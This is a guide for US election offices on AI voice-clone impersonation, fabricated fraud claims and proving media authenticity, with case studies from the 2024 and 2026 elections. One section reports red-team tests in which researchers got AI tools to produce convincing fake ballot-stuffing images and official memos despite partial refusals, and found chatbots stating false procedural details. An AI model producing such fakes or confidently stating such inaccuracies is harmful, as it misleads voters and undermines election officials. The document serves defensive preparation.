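The clearest real cases of voice cloning in this period involved federal leaders. An FBI alert of May 2025 described texts and AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior US officials. They mainly targeted current and former federal and state officials and their contacts, according to Gov1 (2025), and tried to move them to another platform or a link where the attackers could take over their accounts. Someone then used a clone of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact a governor, a member of Congress and at least three foreign ministers, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Calling Trump Officials Using an AI Clone*. An attacker could use the same approach to target a state election director's email account, though neither campaign was about elections.

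The known cases closer to election offices were cruder. In October 2025, people in Iowa received texts in the names of local officials and candidates, asking them to reply with the issues that should be the top priority. The Iowa Secretary of State's Office said the people named had not sent the texts, and advised county auditors, who run Iowa's elections, to report them to the police. The purpose is unclear, though a reply would show that somebody reads messages at that number. Texts like these can be produced without AI, by filling a name and a town into a template. In July 2026, Rhode Island's secretary of state told voters to delete an email that the state had not authorised, according to Now 93.3's *Rhode Island Department Of State Alerts Voters To Phishing Scam* (2026).

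On October 16, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that attackers could use AI to write emails and texts that appear to come from election authorities (EconoTimes, *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms*, 2026). On election day, a state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its drop-box locator (DiMolfetta, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, 2026). Some of that traffic may have been voters looking for a drop box.

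No public case seems to have emerged in either year of anyone using a cloned voice to give orders to an American polling place. In 2022 the FBI and CISA said they had no reports that cyber activity had ever stopped a registered voter from casting a ballot (CISA, 2022). The risk is therefore still mostly hypothetical, but the precautions are worth taking because most cost very little and they also stop human impostors and honest mistakes.

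### What the domain counts show

Attackers usually create lookalike websites and email addresses by registering a domain, the name that follows the @ sign in an email address. The security firm Check Point counted new domains for a report published on June 1, 2026. In January it found about 1,300 containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to Check Point's *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026). Between April 13 and May 14 it found about 1,140 and roughly 4,000, respectively, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026). New "election" domains fell by about an eighth, while new "vote" domains rose by about a third.

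Check Point cautioned that registering a domain doesn't prove malicious activity. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) left that caution out of its headline. Many of the names probably belong to candidates, who often put "vote" before their surname, and others to school boards or fan contests. If Check Point searched for strings of letters, it would also have counted names containing "selection" or "devoted". The firm also sells protection against such sites, and the download page for its *2026 Elections Report* warns that local governments are "in the crosshairs".

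The counts would be more useful if compared with those for the spring of 2022, or with the number of domains that went on to host a fake election page. A county clerk needs to find only the much smaller number of sites and accounts that imitate her own office. Harris and colleagues recommend searching regularly for the names of the office and its key staff, ideally every day from the week before voting begins. When staff find a copy, they should save it as they would a threatening post, ask the hosting company to remove it, tell the state election office and post the correct information. The guide suggests practising until the office can update its website and all its accounts in under 30 minutes.

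### Checks that do not depend on spotting the fake

In 2024 Harris and colleagues advised staff to listen for robotic speech and watch for lip movements that don't match the words, but warned that nobody can always identify AI-made material. Those clues have become much less reliable as the tools have improved. It is safer to ignore how a message sounds and confirm it through a channel the sender did not choose.

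To check a phone call, staff hang up and call the person back on a number the office already had, never one the caller supplied. The guide recommends setting up a number that staff and polling-place captains can call about any unusual or urgent request. It should be separate from the public line, which an attacker can jam with calls. The separate line will also jam if every polling place uses it for routine questions, so staff should use it only to check requests about hours, locations, ballot handling, passwords and payments. Likewise, if a vendor's email asks for payment to a new bank account or for a software update, the clerk calls the number in the signed contract.

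A code word is quicker than a call back but less secure. In its May 2025 alert, the FBI suggested that families agree on a secret word to verify one another. An election office can similarly give each polling place its own word, on paper, at training. Anyone who phones with a change then has to say that word. Workers should never say it first, because an attacker may call a polling place just to learn it. An average jurisdiction has over a hundred temporary workers, so some words will leak, and a correct word should not replace the call back.

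Two people should agree to any change in procedure, as they already do when handling ballots. At a polling place, these can be the chief poll worker and a colleague from the other party. The rule fails if both listen to the same call on speakerphone, because one convincing voice can fool them both. One of them has to make the callback while the other keeps the polling place running under its written instructions, which stay in force unless the change is confirmed.

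Passwords need a different defence, because a clerk who believes she is on the right login page has no reason to call anyone. Many offices add a code sent to a phone, but an attacker can ask for that code on a fake page too and use it on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant sign-in has no code to give away. The clerk registers a physical security key, or a passkey stored on her phone or computer, with the real site. At each login the browser passes the site's address to the key or passkey, which responds only if the address matches the registered one, so a fake site gets nothing useful. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Check Point recommends this kind of sign-in for high-trust accounts.

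Attackers can get into an account even when its owner signs in properly, by tricking the owner into approving an app that the attackers control. In September 2026 Kapko (2026), in *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people*, reported that attackers had used this method since late 2025 to gain long-term access to victims' accounts. The county's IT staff can prevent most of these attacks by allowing only administrators to approve new apps.

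An election office that moves its website and email to a .gov address can tell voters and reporters to distrust any other address, because only government bodies that have proved their identity can register a .gov domain. But many voters won't check how an address ends, and a forger can still put a .gov address in an email's "from" line unless the office has turned on email authentication, which lets receiving systems reject such mail. An attacker who breaks into a .gov mailbox can also send messages that look genuine.

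These checks depend on having the right phone numbers, which staff should keep on paper. An intruder in the office's network could change a shared file, and the network may be down when staff most need it. The list should include the clerk, a deputy, the state election office, the police, the IT department and the vendors, with at least two numbers for the confirmation desk. Staff should date it and replace it before every election. They should check any federal contacts copied from the 2024 guide, since the government has scaled back its help, according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026).

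Staff may still obey a voice that sounds like the boss because questioning it feels rude. The clerk should tell workers at training that she expects them to hang up and call back, even when the caller sounds like her. A few weeks before the election, a colleague can call several of them with a false instruction and count how many call back. The test would also provide evidence that is largely missing, because nobody seems to have compared offices that use these checks with offices that don't.

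### A false order to close early

Suppose a county's polls close at 8 p.m. At 5:40 on election day, the chief poll worker at an elementary school gets a call that shows the county clerk's name and sounds like the clerk. The caller says a judge has ordered the school to close in five minutes because of a ballot mix-up, and that she must send everyone in line to the middle school.

At 5:41 she asks for the code word. The caller insists there's no time, so she hangs up. At 5:42 she tells her colleague from the other party, who agrees to keep the doors open and voting going while she checks. At 5:43 she calls the confirmation number on the printed list, but it's busy. At 5:44 she tries the second number, and a deputy clerk tells her there is no such order. Calling back has stopped the attack four minutes after it began, before any voter noticed, and it would have worked even if the caller had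 known the code word. If nobody had answered at either number, the school would have stayed open, because its written hours apply until somebody confirms a change.

At 5:46 the deputy messages every polling place that voting ends at 8 and asks each to reply. Workers can accept this message without verifying it because it only repeats the printed hours. By 5:55 two more places have reported the same call and one hasn't replied, so the deputy sends somebody there. She also tells the state election office, the police and the FBI, since intentionally lying about the time or place of an election to keep qualified voters from voting is a federal crime (FBI, 2026). The chief poll worker writes down the time, the number displayed and the caller's words.

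If the caller had reported a gas leak, she would have moved people outside first and called the office from there, since leaving the building doesn't end voting. Offices can rehearse cases like this. In a Colorado training session described by the Durango Herald, clerks worked out how to respond to a fake robocall about a shooting at a polling place.

Now suppose she skips the call back. At 5:45 she locks the door and sends 20 people to the middle school, where the pollbook doesn't list them. Some cast provisional ballots and some go home. If her polling place had been serving 50 voters an hour, staying closed until 8 would turn away more than 110 more. Someone will probably complain before then. If the clerk finds out at 6:15 and reopens the polling place at 6:45, about another 50 people will already have found the door locked. If workers have shut down the scanner and printed its totals,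 they may need a technician to restart it. The log will also contain a real, unexplained closure, which people who circulate false clips of the election can point to.

Lawyers may then ask a judge to keep the school open until 9. If the judge agrees, the clerk has to call the polling place about a court order extending its hours, the same story the organisers in Arizona invented. The workers, who have just obeyed one false order, should hang up and call her back.

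## Answering fabricated evidence of fraud

Unlike impersonators, who try to fool election staff, people who fabricate evidence of fraud want to convince voters, so the clerk may first hear of a fake when a reporter calls for comment. The office then has to work out quickly whether any of it is true.

### How readily AI tools make election fakes

Researchers at the Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. They first gave six chatbots written false claims based on election deniers' social media feeds, including claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even under pressure, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) by Ahmed, one of the researchers.

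The chatbots were less reliable on detail. Half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to the team's report, as quoted in Hendrix's interview with Norden, another of the researchers. Claude, for example, rightly dismissed the idea that bribing one worker could rig an election, but added that workers count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Small errors like this can cause trouble for an election office, because a voter who learns that the observers left early may think the office broke the rules.

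The researchers then asked AI tools for pictures, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced convincing false content. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. Another was a federal memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters, and a third showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. According to Norden, the tools often added government seals or real officials that the researchers had not requested. In some cases a tool refused only part of a request and drew the scene without the incriminating detail.

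In October the team reran its image requests on six generators. Only OpenAI had clearly improved. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas earlier it had occasionally made realistic fakes. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports these results, but its title is too strong for a decline at two of six companies.

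The tests show that a persistent person can get a usable fake from any of these tools, but not how often a casual request succeeds or how many people have tried. Better safeguards at the large companies would not stop everyone, since some image generators run on the user's own computer, where no company can refuse a request. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise fakes, including their own, so a voter who asks one to check a picture may be told that a fake is genuine.

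### The staged videos of 2024

The best-known fabricated fraud videos of the 2024 presidential election used actors and props. On October 24, a video spread that seemed to show a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up the ones marked for Donald Trump. Within hours, the county's board of elections called it fake because the envelopes and other materials were not the ones the county used. The next day, the FBI and two other federal agencies blamed Russian operatives.

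In another video a week later, a man who said he was a Haitian immigrant held up several Georgia driver's licences and claimed to be voting in more than one county. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it false the same day and asked social media companies to take it down. The federal agencies attributed it to Russian operatives the following day.

Both rebuttals were quick, and Bucks County's was also easy to check, because any voter with a mail ballot could compare the envelopes. Recent laws would not have helped much. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact. Many of those laws required disclaimers on synthetic media close to an election, but such rules don't apply to a staged video that uses an actor and a prop envelope.

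In 2024, local officials could also expect federal agencies to back them up within a day, but they have less reason to expect that now. Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had stopped supporting the sharing of information about election threats, and that many officials no longer trust it. A county that exposes a fake today would do better to ask the state election office, the sheriff or both local party chairs to confirm its account.

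### What circulated around the 2026 midterms

On the morning of November 3, ballot scanners failed across Westchester County, New York, and workers collected completed ballots in secure bags. Katz (2026), in *Problems reported with voting machines in Westchester*, reported the failures by 8:14 a.m. Early in the afternoon, O'Bier (2026), in *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, described a problem with the ballots' barcodes. By 4:33 p.m., Katz had attributed the failures to a programming update and reported that they affected all but one of the county's municipalities.

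Well before then, social media users had their own explanation, with one post suggesting that Democrats had concentrated on early voting and then stopped people from voting on election day, when more Republicans turn out. The Associated Press (AP), the news agency that supplies many outlets with vote totals, found no credible evidence of anything but a technical fault, according to its *FACT FOCUS* (2026). The most useful rebuttal came from Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake, who said there were "no shenanigans". Because of the fault, officials needed a judge's permission to move thousands of ballots to a warehouse, and counting of the bagged ballots began at 11 the next morning, as Katz reported.

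In Nevada, the AP itself made the mistake. At 3:13 a.m. Eastern time on November 4, its count for a House race jumped by about 120,000 votes for each candidate. About 15 minutes later, some 91,000 of those votes disappeared. The Republican, David Flippo, had led before the jump and trailed after the drop. Four days later Jeff O'Donnell, who searches vote feeds for signs of fraud, posted that Flippo had a net loss of 21,282 votes in a race he lost by 18,896. The AP told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that it had quickly corrected a "vote-entry error".

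O'Donnell's comparison looks damning only if the votes that disappeared were genuine. They had been in the AP's feed, which is not the official count, for a quarter of an hour. O'Donnell admitted he had no evidence of fraud, but he reasonably asked how the error had happened, and the AP's reply didn't answer that question. The fact-checking site Lead Stories published its check on November 13, nine days after the error and five days after the post.

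Much the same thing had happened in June, during the count for mayor of Los Angeles. The Miami Herald reports that the AP sent out votes for two candidates in one update and votes for a third, Spencer Pratt, in another a minute later. People who saw only the first update concluded that Pratt had received no votes from a large batch, and Elon Musk called it fraud. The county's data contained no batch in which any candidate had zero votes.

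Other claims misused older or unrelated material. Lead Stories found that a video supposedly showing investigators uncovering a huge registration fraud in Pennsylvania in November 2026 came from a 2024 press conference, and that the case had ended more than six months before the midterms. A story about Pennsylvania workers destroying Trump ballots began as satire (Lead Stories, October), and one about Georgia counting hundreds of thousands of 2020 ballots twice began on a comedian's Facebook page (Lead Stories, November). In Wisconsin, people compared a list of seven million voters with a population of four million adults, overlooking that the list includes inactive voters, Lead Stories explained.

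Voters were also suspicious of things they had seen for themselves. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Claims That Early Voters' Ballots Were Switched* (2026) looked at reports from voters in Florida, Ohio, Texas and other states that touchscreens had switched their votes. Election officials said the cause was almost always a slip of the finger or a badly calibrated screen, according to AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026). A New York voter complained that her ballot was missing the conservative candidates, but she had been looking at a page of judicial races in which no conservatives were running.

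Some of the most damaging numbers came from the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Pennsylvania a letter about 14,576 suspected noncitizens improperly registered to vote. The state's Republican secretary of the commonwealth, Al Schmidt, wrote in August that DHS officials had admitted they lacked high confidence in the figure, according to Spotlight PA. In Nevada, a claim of about 16,000 noncitizens was reduced to 185 on the voter rolls, according to headlines collected by electionline (2026), a news digest for election officials. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) reported the department's broader admission in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*. Because genuine federal letters have contained similar numbers, the fake memo in the Brennan Center's tests is easier to believe, and a clerk can no longer dismiss such a document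 just because the figure looks absurd.

In all these cases, the checkers' explanations involved typing errors, old footage, jokes, misread lists and faulty equipment, not AI. This suggests that misread real events harmed confidence in the 2026 count more than synthetic media did. The evidence is not conclusive, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and rarely see what people share in private chats. Some of the false stories may also have started as AI-written text, which leaves no obvious trace. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims, but AI had not made all of them, so the total doesn't measure synthetic media.

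The AP noted that officials had reported voting problems in parts of the country but no verified malfeasance in the hours before the polls closed (PBS News). An office that had prepared only for deepfakes would therefore have been unready for most of what circulated in November. Preparing for misread events also covers many deepfakes, because Norden expects the same stories to return at each election, such as ballots found after closing time or a worker stuffing the ballot box. An office can use its existing drop-box log to answer a faked video of ballot stuffing.

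### Logging the claim and checking whether it is true

One person should keep a log of claims about the office. Each entry needs a copy of the post, saved the way staff save threats, the place it names and a plain statement of what it alleges. Reception staff should be able to see the log, so that every caller gets the same answer. A public example is 50501 Vets Election Watch's *Rumor Control*, which activists updated every morning before the midterms. Each rumour had a rating from "true" to "false", a source and the time of the latest change. One entry concerned vote switching in Sevier County, Tennessee, where officials tested the machines, blamed sensitive screens and handed out styluses. The group has its own politics, so its format is a better model than its verdicts.

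Next, somebody whom the claim doesn't accuse should find out whether it is true. Before anyone issues a denial, that person should speak to the workers who were there. A quick look at the physical details is often enough, because staff will know whether the room, the uniforms and the envelopes are theirs.

An unusual result should get the same treatment as a video. Bill Redpath, the Libertarian candidate for the US Senate in Ohio, noticed that a socialist candidate had won 11.49 percent in conservative Wyandot County and no more than 3.26 percent in any other county. Redpath (2026), in *I Knew Something Was Wrong with Wyandot County, Ohio's Vote Totals*, explains that workers had run a mock election in one precinct before the election to test the equipment, and nobody had deleted the results. The test votes changed no outcome, and the county was to remove them before the final totals.

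A post saying "fake votes found in Ohio county" would have been literally accurate. If staff had dismissed it as a hoax because it sounded like one, they would have missed a real fault. Candidates and party observers often study the results more closely than anyone else, so an office can give them a direct number for reporting oddities.

### Matching claims to records

Most claims about fraud concern something the office already records. A clerk can prepare a list like the one below before the election, adding who keeps each record and where.

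| Claim | Records to check | Limits and common traps |
|---|---|---|
| Workers destroyed ballots | Ballot reconciliation, the spoiled-ballot log, the chain of custody, and a genuine ballot or envelope to compare with the picture | Reconciliation can't account for a mail ballot that never reached the office |
| Somebody stuffed a drop box | The drop-box log, camera footage, and the signature checks on the envelopes | Some states let people return ballots for relatives |
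| Machines switched votes | Equipment tests, the paper ballots, and a hand count of some of them | Paper doesn't help if a voter never looked at the printout |
| Votes appeared or vanished overnight | The county's own time-stamped results | News feeds may combine or split batches, or contain typing errors |
| Workers counted ballots twice | The number of cast vote records, the number of ballots, and the number of voters who took part | A double count in one batch can hide an omission in another |
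| Ballots went uncounted | Stored ballots compared with counted ballots, by precinct and by day | A total from a rebuilt database may leave out earlier results |
| There are more voters than adults | The voter list, split into active and inactive registrations | Copies of the list from different dates will differ |
| Noncitizens voted | Each person's registration file, proof of citizenship and voting history | Old government records may miss people who have since become citizens |
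| A ballot lacked candidates or had marks on it | The sample ballot for that address, and the poll workers' written instructions | Rules on marking differ between places |
| An agency found fraud or opened an investigation | Confirmation from the agency, through a number the office already had | Genuine announcements can be out of date or wrong |

Election officials can answer the claim about destroyed ballots by reconciling the ballot counts. Suppose a precinct received 1,200 blank ballots. At closing time it has 640 cast, 22 spoiled and 538 unused, which adds up to 1,200, and the pollbook lists 640 voters. If a worker had torn up 30 of the cast ballots, only 610 would remain for 640 voters. Replacing the torn ballots with blank ones would bring the count of cast ballots back to 640 but leave the unused pile 30 short. To hide the loss, the worker would also have to falsify the log of unused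 ballots, which would usually require help from a colleague from the other party.

Checking a claim of fraud involving mail ballots requires different records. If someone destroyed an envelope before it reached the office, the count of received ballots would still be correct. The evidence would have to come from the list of voters who requested ballots but didn't return them, together with complaints from any who say they did. Many states let voters track their envelopes, so a clerk there can invite anyone worried by a video to look up their ballot.

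Election offices should answer a claim that machines switched votes by having people check the paper ballots. After Arizona's July 2026 primary, Maricopa County had 22 three-person boards count ballots by hand, with no more than two members of any party on each. The boards worked from 9 a.m. to 2:20 p.m. on a Saturday and checked 26 batches of about 200 early ballots, out of more than 590,000 cast, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's official report (2026). A clerk can tell a sceptic when and where the count took place and which parties took part, which is more persuasive than an assurance that the machines are accurate.

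Voter lists keep changing, and people can mistake the changes for fraud. The group Unite4Freedom compared records Texas released at different times, and people took the differences as proof that ballots had vanished and reappeared during the primaries. Lead Stories pointed out that the voter ID numbers in those records are not ballots. Offices can reduce this confusion by putting the date and a short explanation of each column at the top of the file.

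### Publishing within hours

An early answer matters because, until it comes, people may have seen only the accusation. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives the example of the AI-made images and misidentified photographs that spread after federal agents shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. Many of the images were unsophisticated, but they appeared before any official details did, and the publication argues that they had already shaped what people believed by the time corrections came out. That claim rests on observation rather than measurement, and nobody seems to have tested how much more an answer achieves after three hours than after a day.

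By responding quickly, the office also risks denying something that turns out to be true. Publishing in two stages reduces that risk. In the first statement, within an hour or two, the office says what it already knows and when it will say more. For example, it could write: "A video posted today appears to show someone putting a stack of ballots into the drop box at Oak Street library. Workers emptied and sealed that box at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and the log is on our website. We are checking the camera footage and will post what we find by 5 p.m."

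The office publishes the second statement at five, even if the check isn't finished. It gives the result, attaches the record and names someone to call. If the footage shows a person with several envelopes, the office says so, explains what the law allows, and says whether it has told the police. The office doesn't need to use either statement to repost the video, which would give it a new audience, or to accuse whoever shared it, who may believe it.

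Statements should also avoid promising too much. Nevada's secretary of state told Lead Stories that votes are never removed from a candidate's totals. That may be accurate for how Nevada reports results, but Wyandot County had to remove votes from its totals for a good reason. An office that has made that promise will look dishonest the first time it corrects a mistake by lowering a total. It is safer to say that totals can change until the canvass ends and that the office will publish the reason for any reduction.

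The office should post its answer on its own website as dated text, not only as a picture on social media. Reporters can copy text, and search engines and chatbots can find it. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots did well on old, heavily debunked stories, but Hendrix worried that they will have little to draw on when a claim is new. For the first few hours, the office's page may be the only accurate source.

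Outsiders usually can't refute a claim as firmly as the office it concerns. When a story spread that Texas had opened an investigation into 30,000 cases of voter fraud after the midterms, Lead Stories looked for an announcement by the secretary of state or news reports and found neither. That is reasonable evidence against the story, but a denial from the agency would have settled the question.

### Correcting real errors openly

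In Lucas County, Ohio, a claim that thousands of votes had gone missing would have been correct. Early voting began there on October 6. About two days later, workers noticed that a library levy question appeared on ballots in a precinct outside the library's district, and they had to rebuild the election database. By then, voters had cast 2,567 ballots. Workers saved the results from those ballots on external storage devices but never loaded them back into the system, and the county certified its results on November 23 without them.

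The paper ballots were safe in storage the whole time. Staff found the error while preparing for a recount in a state House race that the Republican, Edward Schimmel, appeared to have won by 40 votes. Knutson (2026) explains in *Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House race* that they had thousands more paper ballots than counted votes. With the missing votes included, the Democrat, David Fournier, led by 312.

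The recount was automatic only because the original margin was so small. If Schimmel had appeared to win by several hundred votes, nobody would have been preparing for a recount, although Ohio also requires an audit after each election. Comparing stored and counted ballots before certification would have exposed the gap, and the board admitted that it should have caught the mistake by then. If an election office had told the public in November that the total included every ballot, it would have been wrong for weeks, though in good faith.

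The board was open about the failure once it knew. ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026) reports that it published the number of ballots and the cause, apologised to the voters and candidates, amended the certified results, and approved an independent review. It also kept the scheduled recount, although the new margin no longer required one. The state's Republican secretary of state, Frank LaRose, sent a bipartisan team to observe and suggested that the county needed new leadership. The error is still serious, but the public now has an account that people from both parties can check against the paper records.

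A good correction gives the size of the error, who found it and how, whether it could change a result, and what the office will do to prevent a repeat. The AP's explanation of the Nevada jump left out the cause, which is partly why O'Donnell remained suspicious. Pennsylvania officials did better on one election day when a county's poll books left out about 75,000 third-party and unaffiliated voters. They supplied extra books by mid-afternoon, and the county promised a formal review, according to AM 920 The Answer's *2 Pennsylvania counties had to replace poll books*. In a second county, the state had supplied voter data from the wrong year, which it called "human error", but at least at first it said nothing specific about preventing another.

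Hostile accounts will quote an admission of error for years, but concealing the error does more harm. The canvass, an audit, a lawsuit or a losing candidate is likely to reveal it eventually, and the office will then have to explain its silence as well as its mistake.

### When not to reply

Most false posts about an election office reach very few people, and a public denial may spread them further. Every claim goes into the log, but only some need an answer. A clerk should reply publicly if a claim could cause people to miss their chance to vote, accuses an identifiable worker, has drawn questions from reporters or several voters, or is spreading quickly in the county. A false claim about a deadline or a closed polling place needs a reply even when few people have seen it, because anyone who believes it may miss the chance to vote.

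Private replies suit the cases in between. If one voter emails about an odd post, the clerk can reply with the record attached and not post anything publicly. If a claim repeats an old one, staff can send a link to the earlier answer. Jokes and satire usually need no response until people begin to take them seriously, as happened with the comedian's story about Georgia.

Offices make mistakes both by answering too often and by answering too rarely. A clerk who answers every provocation has no time for the canvass and leads the public to expect daily denials. If the office never answers, a claim may be widely believed in the county before anyone has looked at the drop-box log. It helps to recheck each logged claim after a few hours, since a post with 40 views at noon may have 40,000 by evening. Staff should also log their reason for staying silent, in case somebody later accuses the office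 of hiding something.

### What experiments show about corrections

Warning voters about election falsehoods in advance reduces belief in them, although not by much. Linegar and colleagues tested AI-assisted articles that warned American voters about five common falsehoods. On average, belief in the falsehoods fell by half a point on a ten-point scale, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Confidence in elections rose, and the articles worked for both Democrats and Republicans. A half-point drop won't convert a committed believer, but it might matter for the many people who are only half persuaded.

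Bruns and colleagues compared warning people before they saw false claims about COVID-19 and climate change with correcting the claims afterwards, in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Both helped, and corrections did slightly better. Naming the European Commission as the source made little difference overall, but it made the false claims harder to give up for people who distrusted the European Union. A county clerk whom some voters suspect of rigging the count has the same problem, so Lawler's remark about Westchester was probably worth more than any statement from the county.

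A third group, including the political scientists John Carey and Brendan Nyhan, ran experiments in the United States and Brazil. Telling people about security procedures in advance raised their confidence in elections, as did corrections from people with no political interest in making them. Explaining the procedures worked better without a warning that others would try to mislead people.

Participants in these studies read the correction because the researchers put it in front of them. A county can't do that, and people who distrust it are the least likely to visit its website. The experiments also used written claims, so they don't show how well a written correction would counter a realistic video.

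Explaining procedures beforehand still takes little effort, and the office can use rumours from the last election to choose which ones to explain. In October, it could tell voters that late mail ballots may change the leader overnight, that totals arrive in batches, that the AP's numbers aren't the official ones, and why poll workers sometimes write on ballots. These explanations won't stop every rumour. In October 2026, California's secretary of state had already explained that the small holes in some return envelopes help blind and partially sighted voters find where to sign, but a video claiming that the holes in Ventura County's envelopes exposed people's votes spread anyway. When the AP asked, though, the county could explain that workers also use one of the holes to check that the envelope is empty, and that voters can fold the ballot and insert it either way round.

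## Proving which images, recordings and documents are real

Bucks County could expose the torn-ballot video quickly because its staff saw that the envelopes were wrong. A better fake may contain no such mistake, and closer inspection won't reliably reveal it. In a 2022 experiment described in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), people did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and image generators have improved much since.

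Technology companies have therefore built tools that examine the file itself. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that shows who or what made the file and how it has changed. A *watermark* is a visible or hidden mark in a file that shows AI made it. A *detector* is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it.

### How a provenance record works

Most signed records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes the Associated Press, Google, OpenAI and Sony, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Companies often call these records Content Credentials.

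Suppose a clerk photographs a sealed drop box with a camera that follows the standard. The camera runs the image through a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string. The camera adds this hash to a list of statements about the photograph, such as which device took it, and signs the list with a secret key. C2PA (2025) calls this package a manifest.

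Anyone who receives the file can check it with free software, which calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the list. The software uses the signer's public key, which comes in a certificate, to confirm that the matching secret key produced the signature. It also checks whether the coalition trusts the organisation that issued the certificate. If someone has erased the seal from the picture, the hashes will differ. A forger who writes a new hash into the list will invalidate the signature, and can't produce a new valid signature without the secret key.

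A successful check shows that someone with the signing key signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since. A clerk could still sign a photograph of a staged scene, and C2PA states that its records don't establish whether the information in them is true.

The hashing and signing are sound, but the rules for using them have gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) reported the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They put a false location into a photograph from a Google phone, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning because the phone's signature did not cover that field. This matters to election offices because many disputes are about which building a picture shows. Separately, Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked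 the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid.

The researchers advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, is more hopeful. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that checks can reach high confidence when companies combine signed records with hidden watermarks, though they accept that an ordinary offline camera can't reach that level without secure hardware. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a county. A valid record on a stranger's photograph is a good reason to contact the photographer, but it doesn't prove what happened.

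### How hidden watermarks work

To add a hidden watermark, an image generator changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. A matching decoder can find the pattern later, often even after the picture has been cropped or compressed, because the mark is part of the image itself. The pattern may contain an identification number that leads back to a signed record, which is why Young and colleagues want companies to use both watermarks and signed records.

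A watermark decoder finds only the pattern it was built for, so a negative result from Google's decoder does not rule out that a picture came from another company's generator. Forgers can also use a public decoder to defeat the watermark, by altering the picture a little at a time until the decoder stops finding it. Watermarks in text are weaker still, since someone can usually remove them by rewording, so they offer an election office little help with AI-written letters.

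AI companies mark their output in different ways. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers made files with popular tools and checked them for every kind of mark. A ChatGPT image had both a C2PA record and SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google developed. A Grok image had a C2PA record but no SynthID. An image from Meta AI had only an unsigned tag, which anyone can edit.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

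People often remove provenance records by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that taking a screenshot, re-encoding the file and most kinds of upload remove the record. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved a copy without it.

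Most genuine pictures never had a provenance record. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, had checked 6,845 images by July 2026 and found C2PA records in 15 of them (0.22 percent) (IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026)). A rule that treated unsigned images as suspicious would have cast doubt on almost all of these images. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that such a rule could work only if people signed both real and synthetic content. An election office should therefore expect the record to be missing from an honest voter's phone video, as well as from a forgery whose maker has removed it.

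Social media platforms have made the problem worse by removing records of where videos came from. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes uploading a Sora video that carried a valid record, which all eight platforms removed. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to see.

Later results were better but still patchy. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that in a second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that the platforms read different signals, such as Pinterest recognising OpenAI's records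 but not Google's. The test was also easy, because the auditor used well-known tools and didn't try to hide anything.

### What California's law requires

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on August 2, 2026, and the legislature rewrote parts of it less than two months later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the rules as they have stood since September 30. Anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system makes or alters, as far as is technically feasible. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

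The company must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered a file. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but the amended law has no minimum. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the amendment, argued that such labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

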